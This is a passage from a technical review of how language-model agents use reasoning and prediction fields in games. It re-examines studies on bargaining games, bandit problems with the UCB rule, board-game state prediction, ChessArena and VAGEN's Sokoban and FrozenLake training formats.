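The same problem affects the bargaining game. Each player demands a share of 20 points. If the demands add up to more than 20, only the player with the lower demand scores, receiving 80% of it. Against a level-3 opponent, whose most common demand is 17, the answer marked correct is 16. That earns about 5.7 points on average, because the opponent often demands 16 or less, while a demand of 13 earns about 9.4. The very low accuracy in this game therefore isn't good evidence that the models respond badly.

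In this second condition, accuracy was higher when a model's reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, accuracy was 21% with such a mention and 10% without. This reasoning was optional, and the models may have used it more often in the easier games, so the comparison doesn't establish that a field requiring it would help.

### When a prediction field helps

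A prediction field is most likely to help when the opponent is predictable, the model predicts correctly, and the model then uses the prediction to choose its move. The best move must also depend on what the opponent does, as it does in Battle of the Sexes but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The inspection game is an exception, because even a poor prediction can help there by breaking a habit of the model's that the opponent exploits.

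Before asking the model to predict the opponent's next move, designers can put the true move in the prompt, as Riemer and colleagues did, to test whether the model responds well to it. If play doesn't improve, asking for a prediction is unlikely to help, and clearer instructions about using the payoffs may do more. If play does improve, designers can then test whether the model predicts well enough.

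Training may improve both steps. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a model that first infers the opponent's private information and then uses that inference to choose a move. Training alternates between the two steps and rewards inferences that predict what the opponent does next, so it doesn't need the hidden information as a label. In bargaining and Kuhn poker, the model outperformed both prompted models and a model trained without the separate inference step. Experiments that altered the model's inferences also indicated that these inferences influenced its moves.

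## Bandit problems: correct calculations followed by the wrong action

In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards are unknown. On about 90% of turns, Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, correctly calculated which option a standard rule recommends, but it chose that option on only 22%. Some models in matrix games likewise predicted the opponent's move correctly and then chose a move that didn't fit the prediction. The failure is easier to measure in bandit problems because a program can calculate the recommended choice on every turn.

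### Bandits and the upper confidence bound

The full name, multi-armed bandit, comes from slot machines. Each option, or arm, pays a random amount around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player has a limited number of turns and can use each one to choose the option that has paid best so far or to learn more about another. A greedy player always chooses the option that has paid best so far, and may never discover that a neglected one pays more.

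The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule balances the two by adding a bonus for options the player has rarely tried:

UCB(a) = average reward from a + α · √(ln t / nₐ)

Here t is the number of turns so far, nₐ is the number of times the player has tried option a, and α sets the size of the bonus. The player chooses the option with the highest total. With α = 1, a game might look like this after ten turns:

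| Option | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.58 |
| Blue | 4 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Green | 1 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

A greedy player chooses red, which has the best average. The UCB rule chooses green, because one poor result is weak evidence that green is bad. With α = 0.5 the rule would choose red too, so a program that checks a model's calculation must use the same α as the model. An untried option has an infinite bonus, so the rule tries it first, whatever α is.

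### Correct values, greedy choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), a Google DeepMind study first released in 2025, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B play 64 bandits for 50 turns each. On every turn, they prompted the model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each option and choose accordingly. A program marked the calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right option, even if the numbers were slightly off.

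The researchers then sorted the model's choices into three groups. An "optimal" choice has the highest UCB value of all options. A "greedy" choice has the highest UCB value among the options already tried, but not the highest overall. All remaining choices are "other". The table shows each combination as a percentage of all turns.

| Calculation | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
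| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

Schmied and colleagues give the greedy share as both 58% and 64%. The calculation was correct and the choice greedy on 58% of all turns, which is 64% of the turns with a correct calculation (58.1 / 90.3), but the figure's caption describes the 58% as a share of the turns with a correct calculation. The 21% they report for optimal choices is also a share of all turns, equal to 24% of those with a correct calculation. They give the share of correct calculations as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, while the cells add up to 90%. These differences are too small to matter.

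A program that picked the option to which the model assigned the highest value would have chosen correctly about four times as often as the model did.

The definition of "greedy" narrows the result. Once the model has tried every option, the best tried option is also the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. Greedy errors can therefore occur only while an option remains untried, and each one is a failure to try something new. The calculation is also easy on those turns, because the model only has to notice that an option is untried and give it an infinite value. At least 64% of the correct calculations came from such turns, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that the model can do the arithmetic.

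In one printed reply, the model had tried only the blue and green buttons after 11 turns. It wrote a value of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for all the others, then stated that green had the highest value and chose it. Both finite values contain arithmetic errors, but these didn't affect the choice, since any untried button has a higher value. The model went wrong when it named green as the highest, which contradicts the values it had just written. Its action matched that conclusion. Schmied and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

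They tried stronger wording, including a hint that options with infinite values are strictly better than the rest. They report similar findings with all of these prompts but give no figures. They also don't compare rewards under the UCB prompt with rewards under a plainer one, so the experiment can't show whether writing the values improved play.

### Reasoning and exploration

A separate experiment compared an action-only prompt with free reasoning. Each model played 64 bandits with ten options for 50 turns, and the researchers counted how many options it tried at least once.

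| Model | Action-only prompt | Free reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | about 25% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | about 25% | 65% |

With reasoning, the larger models tried six or seven options instead of two or three. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also generally tried more options when they reasoned. The models that reasoned also had lower regret, so they earned more. Trying more options isn't enough to achieve this, since a player choosing at random would try more than 99% of them in 50 turns and earn little.

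Even with reasoning, the models mostly stopped exploring after about ten turns. Extending the game to 100 turns made no difference to the two Gemma models tested. Having a program try every option once before the model took over helped most. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B then came close to the UCB rule's results. This fits the pattern in the table of choices, because trying everything first removes the only situation where a greedy error can occur.

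### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning and chose an option, and training reinforced the outputs that led to higher rewards. After training, the share of the ten options that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points, and the model's regret fell. The results for the 9B model are less clear, because the main text reports lower regret after training but an appendix notes that the untrained model did better in one comparison.

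Reasoning still mattered after training. A 2B model trained to output only its choice barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. With a limit of 16 or 64 tokens per turn, the trained model did poorly even though the prompt told it to reason. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 brought it level with the trained 9B model. These tests changed the length of the reply along with the reasoning, and no filler condition separated the two. At the 512-token limit, a 50-turn game can use up to about 25,000 tokens.

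In another experiment, they trained the 2B model on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, once with the calculations written out and once with only the choices. Both versions came close to the rule's own results, so a model can apparently learn to imitate the rule without writing down any values, at least in a task this simple.

In tic-tac-toe, reinforcement learning raised the 2B model's average return against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The return is the share of wins minus the share of losses, so the model could have won many more than the 15% of games that Schmied and colleagues report for the 0.15 figure. Against a strong search program, the return rose from −0.95 to 0, the same as drawing every game. The prompt listed the legal moves, and without that list the trained model's return against the random player was only 0.45.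 All of these models reasoned before moving, so the gains show the effect of training, not of reasoning.

During training, the model could write anything as long as its reply contained "ACTION=" followed by a choice, and the program used the last match. The researchers preferred this to separate marked blocks for the thought and the action because the models sometimes wrote malformed replies, which were a particular concern early in training. In preliminary tests, the looser format handled these better and gave better results, though the researchers published no numbers for the comparison. The model lost 5 points for a reply with no valid choice, and this penalty was enough to make it produce only valid choices from early in training.

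Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap, but they ran the UCB test only on the untrained 27B model. The 2B and 9B models struggled to calculate the values and to put them between the required tags, so the paper does not measure the gap before and after training. Its indirect evidence is that the trained models explored more and generally earned more.

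### Smaller models and frontier models

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with and without training. In January 2026, they repeated the UCB test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on a 7B model they had trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers for answers. Each model played 64 three-option bandits for 50 turns each.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PaperGuide-7B |
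|---|---|---|
| Calculation correct | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Right choice when the calculation was correct | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The trained model acted on its correct calculations more often, but both models rarely calculated correctly. Guessing among three options would identify the best one 33% of the time, so the models' rates of 14% and 17% probably reflect missing or unreadable values as well as bad arithmetic. These models mainly failed to identify the best option, whereas Gemma 2 27B mainly failed to act on its correct calculations. With only three options, a player also runs out of untried ones quickly, so it has fewer chances to make the greedy errors that were most common in the earlier test.

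Neither study tested frontier models. The closest test is from July 2026, when *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compared four of them in a supply-chain game. Each model manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while six hidden factors, such as demand and port congestion, change. The model must include a written rationale with every order. A second model lists the problems named in the rationale, and Deb and Krishnan compare this list with the true state of the hidden factors. A model's skill score is 0 if it performs as well as a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 if it performs as well as a program given the same weekly information plus the true probabilities behind it.

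| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill score | Weeks out of stock, problem named | Weeks out of stock, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models identified problems about equally well, yet two of them did worse overall than the rule that ignores every warning sign. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left but ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as available, even though it had identified the port congestion delaying many of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, when customers were buying about 20 a week.

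Deb and Krishnan call the fourth column the knowing–doing rate, but it is a poor measure of the gap between knowing and doing. Models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more damaging. The rate also misses overspending, and a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier.

In a bandit problem, correct UCB values determine the choice, but a correct diagnosis of port congestion doesn't determine how much to order or by which route. In some of these failures, then, the model may have failed to work out the right order, rather than worked it out and chosen another. The skill scores are good evidence that frontier models can describe a situation correctly and still respond badly, but they don't show how often such a model would act against its own calculation.

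### Scoring the steps between a field and a move

Gemma's intermediate score would be 90%, but its rate of correct choices would be 22%, so a correct field is not evidence that the model used the field to choose its move. Even a correct field followed by a correct move is not evidence of this, because the model may have reached the move some other way.

A reasoning field may have no influence on the move if it comes after the model has settled on one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning about a small maze and made it choose a direction each time. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the model stated its choice explicitly, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. The reasoning text as a whole still matters,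 though. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text.

Part of a measured gap between reasoning and action can also come from how researchers extract the conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator to separate the step from reasoning to conclusion from the step from conclusion to action. When the model marked its conclusion with an explicit tag, the action contradicted it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% of the time for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program extracted the conclusion from free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 22% to 26%.

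A bandit prompt could use the same idea by adding a field between the values and the move where the model names the option with the highest value. A program could then check whether the written values rank the right option highest, whether the named option has the highest written value, and whether the move matches the named option. Gemma's printed reply would fail only the second check, which suggests fixing how the model compares values before fixing how it chooses an action.

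Even a perfect score on all three checks would show only that the model follows the UCB rule, which doesn't always earn the most. With 20 options and 50 turns, the untrained 9B and 27B Gemma models had lower regret than the rule, which spends 20 of those turns trying each option once. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, likewise found that models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploring less. Designers should therefore report the rewards alongside the checks.

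An experimenter can test whether the model uses the values by editing them, as Somov and colleagues did with other kinds of fields. In the three-option example, the experimenter could change red's value from 1.58 to 1.98 and ask the model to choose again. A model that relies on the values should switch from green to red.

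## Board games: how accurately models predict future positions

Fields in a bandit problem summarise results the model has already seen, but in a board game designers can also ask for future positions, such as the board after the model's move and the opponent's reply. Such a field helps only if the model can predict the position, does so when prompted, and chooses a better move as a result. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these predictions far more thoroughly than their effect on moves. In the largest test, the best model correctly predicted the effect of one move 96% of the time and of five moves 73% of the time.

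### Predicting states in 35 games

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in Game Description Language, a formal language for stating rules to game-playing programs. In this language, a state is a list of facts, such as which piece stands on each square, and the rules determine which facts hold after a move. A program can therefore compute the ground truth exactly. The models had four tasks:

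- Given a state and a move, write the next state.
- Given a state, list every legal move.
- Given a sequence of moves from the start of the game, write the final state.
- Choose a sequence of legal moves, good or bad, and write the final state.

The study scores each answer in two ways. Exact match requires every fact to be correct and none to be missing. Set overlap, also called the Jaccard index, gives partial credit:

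overlap = (facts in both lists) / (facts in either list)

Overlap can make a poor prediction look good. Suppose a chess position consists of 65 facts, one for each square and one for whose turn it is. An ordinary move changes three of them. A model that copied the old position unchanged would still get 62 facts right. The copy and the correct answer contain 68 distinct facts between them, so the overlap would be 62/68, or 0.91.

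The table shows the percentage of exact matches averaged over all 35 games, with the overlap in brackets. The last two rows use sequences of five moves.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 96 (0.995) | 84 (0.977) | 81 (0.975) | 31 (0.823) |
| Legal moves | 84 (0.963) | 69 (0.886) | 71 (0.865) | 14 (0.486) |
| State after five given moves | 73 (0.865) | 59 (0.843) | 39 (0.688) | 13 (0.493) |
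| Five chosen moves and final state | 65 (0.808) | 47 (0.616) | 35 (0.561) | 10 (0.175) |

The prompts required the answer alone. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't produce hidden reasoning, so it had to write each state without working anything out first. The other three models can reason before their visible reply, which may explain some of the gap between them and Llama.

Connect Four was one of the easier games and chess one of the harder ones. These are again percentages of exact matches:

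| Game and task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, next state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Connect Four, legal moves | 100 | 95 | 75 | 0 |
| Connect Four, after five moves | 100 | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Chess, next state | 85 | 85 | 80 | 15 |
| Chess, legal moves | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess, after five moves | 65 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

In Connect Four, either Gemini model would therefore nearly always fill in a prediction field correctly. In chess, even the best model rarely listed every legal move, so if prompted to consider all of them, it would usually miss some or include illegal ones.

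### Do errors compound?

If a model predicts each move correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five moves in a row right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured rate of 73% is close to this, partly by coincidence.

Errors cluster in particular games. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no next-state errors in 21 of the 35 games, so its expected five-move accuracy is higher than its average rate would suggest. Raising each game's own rate to the fifth power and then averaging gives a fairer estimate:

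| Model | One move, state given | Expected after five moves | Measured after five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 83% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 56% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 14% | 13% |

The expected figures are probably slightly too high, because each game has only about 20 test cases and a perfect score on those doesn't guarantee a true rate of 100%.

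In the five-move task, the model must also first work out the starting position from the rules. Świechowski and colleagues ran this task with sequences of different lengths, which helps separate the effect of that step from the effect of the moves. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

| Number of moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 84 | 80 | 79 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
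| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 59 | 57 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35 | 41 | 38 | 38 | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the position after one move incorrectly 14% of the time. If every later move had carried the same independent risk of error, its accuracy after five moves would have been 48%. GPT-OSS 120B was no less accurate after ten moves than after one. Much of the failure therefore had a cause other than errors accumulating with each move.

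Some of the prediction errors came from strict marking. In two small versions of checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state perfectly when it had the current one, but almost never matched the answer when it started from the rules. The rules list the white squares at the start and then silently drop them, because no piece ever uses them. The models kept them in the list, a formal error that wouldn't affect the choice of move.

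Formatting errors probably explain other failures. In Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% after five moves but 90% after ten. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the low score to complex interactions that amplify early errors, but that can't explain why the model did better on the longer sequence. Misplaced brackets are a more likely cause, since they also report that the model repeatedly made this mistake in Battlebrushes while getting the relevant facts right.

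Llama 3.3 70B's scores rise and fall with odd and even numbers of moves. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that its irregular results reflect chance or spurious patterns, but results from a large version of tic-tac-toe suggest a simpler reason. After four and ten moves, the model had no exact matches, but its overlap scores were 0.667 and 0.833. It would get these scores (4/6 and 10/12) by placing every piece correctly and getting one other fact wrong, probably whose turn it is. A designer who saw only the exact-match score of zero would conclude that the model had lost track of the board.

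It therefore makes sense to score the facts in a prediction field that matter for the move separately from the rest, and to predict afresh from the real board each turn instead of relying on an old forecast. In chess puzzles, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a video model's follow-up move was right 41.2% of the time when taken from the original forecast and 52.5% when the model started again from the actual position.

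### Games with obscured names

A model might predict that a rook moves in straight lines because it has read about chess, without using the rules in the prompt. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the game descriptions and repeated the five-move task. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
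|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 59 | 39 | 13 |
| Random strings | 64 | 41 | 8 | 6 |
| Numbered terms (term1, term2) | 58 | 43 | 8 | 1 |
| Unrelated words | 52 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy fell most with unrelated words, perhaps because their ordinary meanings interfere with the rules. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose decline with random strings could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but not GPT-OSS 120B, which lost about four fifths of its correct answers even in the best case. A prediction field that works in a familiar game may therefore fail in a new one with equally simple rules, at least with weaker models.

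### Rebuilding a chessboard from the moves

Świechowski and colleagues asked only for predictions, so their results don't show whether a model tracks the board when it also has to choose a move. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chess. The benchmark's prompts normally show the current position, but in Blindfold mode they give only the moves so far and instruct the model to reconstruct the game before choosing a move.

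In a separate test with 100 positions, DeepSeek R1 reconstructed the board correctly 5% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1% of the time. The notation for a position includes the move number, which many replies got wrong, so the models may have placed the pieces correctly more often. Both models could read a position they were given. When Liu and colleagues showed them a board and named a square, they always identified the piece, and more than 98% of the moves they listed for it were legal.

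The next table compares the moves that models chose when the prompt showed the board with those they chose when it gave only the list of past moves. A "top" move is one of the three best according to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. None of these prompts listed the legal moves. The first four models in the table are reasoning models, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking" models.

| Model | Legal, board shown | Legal, Blindfold | Top, board shown | Top, Blindfold |
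|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |

The thinking models did much worse without the board. Liu and colleagues read their replies and found that R1 and Doubao were trying to reconstruct the board, and that Doubao sometimes got stuck repeating the same moves. R1's illegal moves also came later in games on average, after 112 turns of conversation compared with 72 for its legal moves.

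Game length made little difference to whether the non-thinking models' moves were legal. GPT-4.1's legal and illegal moves both came after 94 turns on average. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, for example by moving the same piece again, instead of reconstructing the board, as the prompt required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to keep track of the position without writing it out. Telling a model to reconstruct the board therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, but a separate field for the board would at least show when it hasn't.

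It is unclear whether models that reconstruct the board better also choose better moves. Liu and colleagues measured reconstruction in only two models, and the one with the lower score found slightly more top moves. R1 made a legal move 45% of the time but reconstructed only 5% of boards correctly, so a legal move doesn't require an exact reconstruction. Comparing results with and without the board shown is more informative, because showing the board is like supplying a perfectly correct field. Showing it roughly doubled R1's rate of top moves and nearly tripled Doubao's, but did not improve Claude 3.7 Sonnet's or Qwen3-235B's, so even a perfect reconstruction would probably not help those two models.

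ChessArena also has an action-only mode called Bullet. Liu and colleagues conclude that forbidding reasoning severely impairs play, but the effect varied by model. With the board and the legal moves shown, Qwen3-235B found a top move 24.9% of the time when reasoning was optional and 17.8% when it was forbidden. GPT-4.1's rates were 25.9% and 25.0%.

### Cogito, Ergo Ludo: predicting the result of each candidate move

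Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent that predicts what its moves will do before it chooses one. The agent starts without knowing the rules and works in a loop:

1. The model summarises the current state and judges how promising it is.
2. For each candidate action, it predicts the next state and the reward in ordinary language.
3. It chooses the action with the best predicted result.
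4. After every five games, it reads records of wins and losses and rewrites two documents, a rulebook and a set of strategic tips, which go into later prompts.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, step 2 draws a piece of reasoning C, a predicted state ŝ and a predicted reward r̂ from the model:

(C, ŝₜ₊₁, r̂ₜ₊₁) ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ, Gₖ)

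Here sₜ is the current state, aₜ the candidate action and Gₖ the current rulebook. The paper describes a prediction for every available action, but the printed prompt requests only the two best candidates. A good move that the model leaves off this shortlist gets no prediction.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the trained agent had success rates of 54% in Minesweeper on a 5×5 grid, 84% in Sokoban with one box, and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The untrained model scored 26% in Minesweeper and 79% in Frozen Lake when it had the true rules. On new layouts, the trained agent still scored 50% in Minesweeper and 94% in Frozen Lake.

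These gains don't isolate the effect of predicting, because the agent also had training, a rulebook and strategic tips, while the untrained model had only the rules. Wang and colleagues ran two tests of the rulebook, but neither removed the predictions. In Minesweeper, the success rate stayed low throughout training when the agent had no rulebook. When the agent wrote the rulebook once and never revised it, its results improved at first and then declined.

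They also tried to train an action-only version, but it failed because of how the training method works. The method has the model play the same layout several times and reinforces whatever the more successful attempts did. Without reasoning, the attempts on any one layout either all succeeded or all failed, so the model had nothing to learn from. Reasoning made the attempts more varied, but any kind of reasoning might have done that. They did not test a version that keeps the analysis of the state and deletes only the predicted results.

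Wang and colleagues did not score the predictions against the true next state either. One of the printed rulebooks suggests that a wrong prediction can still lead to the right move, as with the missed bounce in Pong. The rulebook for Frozen Lake describes a hole both as a wall that the player bumps into without moving and as a hazard that ends the game. A model could predict either result, but both are reasons to go another way.

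### Searching through many predictions

The clearest improvements come from systems that compare many predicted positions. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, a Google DeepMind study, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting row), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, the model can write out the new position, list the best moves with a value for each, and then state its choice. It learned to fill in these intermediate fields through training rather than by following a prompt.

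In chess, the values come from Stockfish, which rates positions in hundredths of a pawn, c. The researchers convert its ratings to chances of winning:

win % = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) gives a value of about 59%. The final choice is a separate field because, in a winning position, many moves can have a value near 100%, and a model that picked freely among them might never finish the game.

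Schultz and colleagues used these predictions in two ways. In external search, a program explores possible continuations and calls the model to supply each new position, its legal moves and their values. The program avoids branches where the model's reply is unreadable, but this wouldn't catch a readable position with a misplaced piece. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of continuations up to three levels deep, then chooses a move. Both methods made the model substantially stronger than it was without search, and external search reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. In one example of internal search, the model initially favoured a mistaken move, but the search found the only winning one.

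This is good evidence that predictions can improve moves, but it comes from a model that was trained on accurate values and had a fixed rule for comparing them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes another way to get accurate predictions, in which a language model writes a program that simulates the game. Once the program predicted every test move correctly, a conventional search using it won 29 games to 1 in Connect Four against the same language model choosing moves directly. The search chose the moves, so the result doesn't show that the language model would have played better with the same predictions in its prompt.

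A general-purpose model that writes predictions may not rely on them much when choosing a move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the continuations in models' written reasoning, then tests which rule best predicts their moves. One rule works back from the end of every line the model considered, another uses only the position right after each candidate move, and a third uses none of the written continuations. The paper found that the models' planning was short-sighted. For such a model, a field that extends the forecast by several moves would add chances for error but have little influence on the move chosen.

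## Sokoban and FrozenLake: training a model to describe and predict the state

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small model under five reply formats, with and without fields for the current and next state. This came closer to isolating the effect of predictions than *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, which did not test its agent with only the predictions removed. In Sokoban, adding both fields raised the success rate only from 0.57 to 0.61. The rate reached 0.79 when training also rewarded correct entries in those fields and assigned credit to each turn separately.

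### Two puzzles and five formats

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Wang and colleagues used 6×6 grids with one box for Sokoban and 4×4 grids for FrozenLake. Puzzles in both games need at least five steps, and the model may take up to three steps per turn for three turns.

The model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. Its input is a picture of the grid, so it has to identify the positions before it can describe them. In ALFWorld, the text already included the location and inventory.

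Suppose the picture shows this position, with P for the player, X for the box, O for the target and # for walls:

```
# # # # # #
# . P . . #
# . . . . #
# . X . . #
# . O . . #
# # # # # #
```

With both fields, a correct turn could look like this:

| Part of the reply | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | The player is above the box, and the box is above the target. |
| Reasoning | Walk down to the box, then push it onto the target. |
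| Prediction | The box will be on the target, with the player just above it. |
| Answer | Down, Down |

The model settles on a plan in the reasoning part before it writes the prediction, so it predicts the result of one plan instead of comparing several. It could still change the answer if the prediction looked bad.

The observation format leaves out the prediction, and the prediction format leaves out the observation. The remaining two formats are free reasoning and action-only.

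Wang and colleagues enforced each format with a reward of 0.5 points for every turn that followed it. The model also earned 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 0.1 for each step without a solution. The format reward doesn't depend on whether the fields are true, so a model could receive it for writing nonsense in them. But it adds up to at most 1.5 points over three turns, far less than the 10 for solving the puzzle. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the two-field format with nearly the same rewards, plus a penalty of 1 point for pushing a box off its target.

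The FrozenLake prompt wrongly warns that the ice is slippery and may send the player sideways. Wang and colleagues had switched slipping off, so a model could reliably predict the results of its moves only after learning to ignore the warning.

### What the formats changed

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on three other tasks: finding an object in a simulated home, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and writing code that reproduces an image. The table shows success rates, except for the image task, where the score measures similarity to the original.

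| Format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm | Image code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Action-only | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Observation | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Prediction | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
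| Both fields | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

In Sokoban, the model did as well with no reasoning as with free reasoning or the observation field alone. The prediction field alone did worse than no reasoning, while both fields together did 4 percentage points better. In FrozenLake, every kind of reasoning did far better than the action-only format. The prediction field alone did best, and both fields together beat free reasoning by only 3 points. The Stanford AI Lab's blog post on VAGEN states that the two-field format came first across all tasks, but the post's table contradicts this. The post also lists free reasoning as 12% better than the action-only format, although the overall scores in the table are 0.67 for free reasoning and 0.28 for action-only.

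About five sixths of the overall advantage over free reasoning comes from navigation and the robot arm rather than the two puzzles. The robot-arm score averages four tasks. In one of them, putting an object in a drawer, the model scored 0.88 with both fields and 0 with free reasoning, and that task alone accounts for half of the overall advantage. The 0.88 may represent only seven successes, since every robot-arm score in the paper is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests eight test cases per task.

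Several zeros in the table look like failed training runs, in which the model probably succeeded too rarely for training to have anything to reinforce. The action-only model scored 0 in navigation, although the untrained model, which was allowed to reason, scored 0.24. The observation format scored 0 with the robot arm, but adding a prediction to the same observation gave 0.91, so the observation field itself is unlikely to have caused the failure. The action-only agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* had a similar problem. A format that helps a model reach its first successes is useful for training, but that doesn't show that a trained model needs the field to choose well.

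Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unclear which differences are stable. The results may vary considerably, since the appendix gives a second score for free reasoning in Sokoban of at most 0.43, compared with 0.57 in the main results. That gap of at least 0.14 is more than three times the gain from adding both fields.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by another group, reports lower scores for the two-field format, with 0.41 in Sokoban and 0.43 in FrozenLake, compared with 0.61 and 0.71 originally. The group allowed four turns instead of three, which should have made the puzzles easier, but sampled the model's replies more randomly. Each score averages three evaluations on 128 puzzles, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training. In a single test on 128 puzzles, chance could shift the difference between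 two formats by about 12 points either way, so the original 4-point gain in Sokoban would be weak evidence of an improvement even if training runs did not vary.

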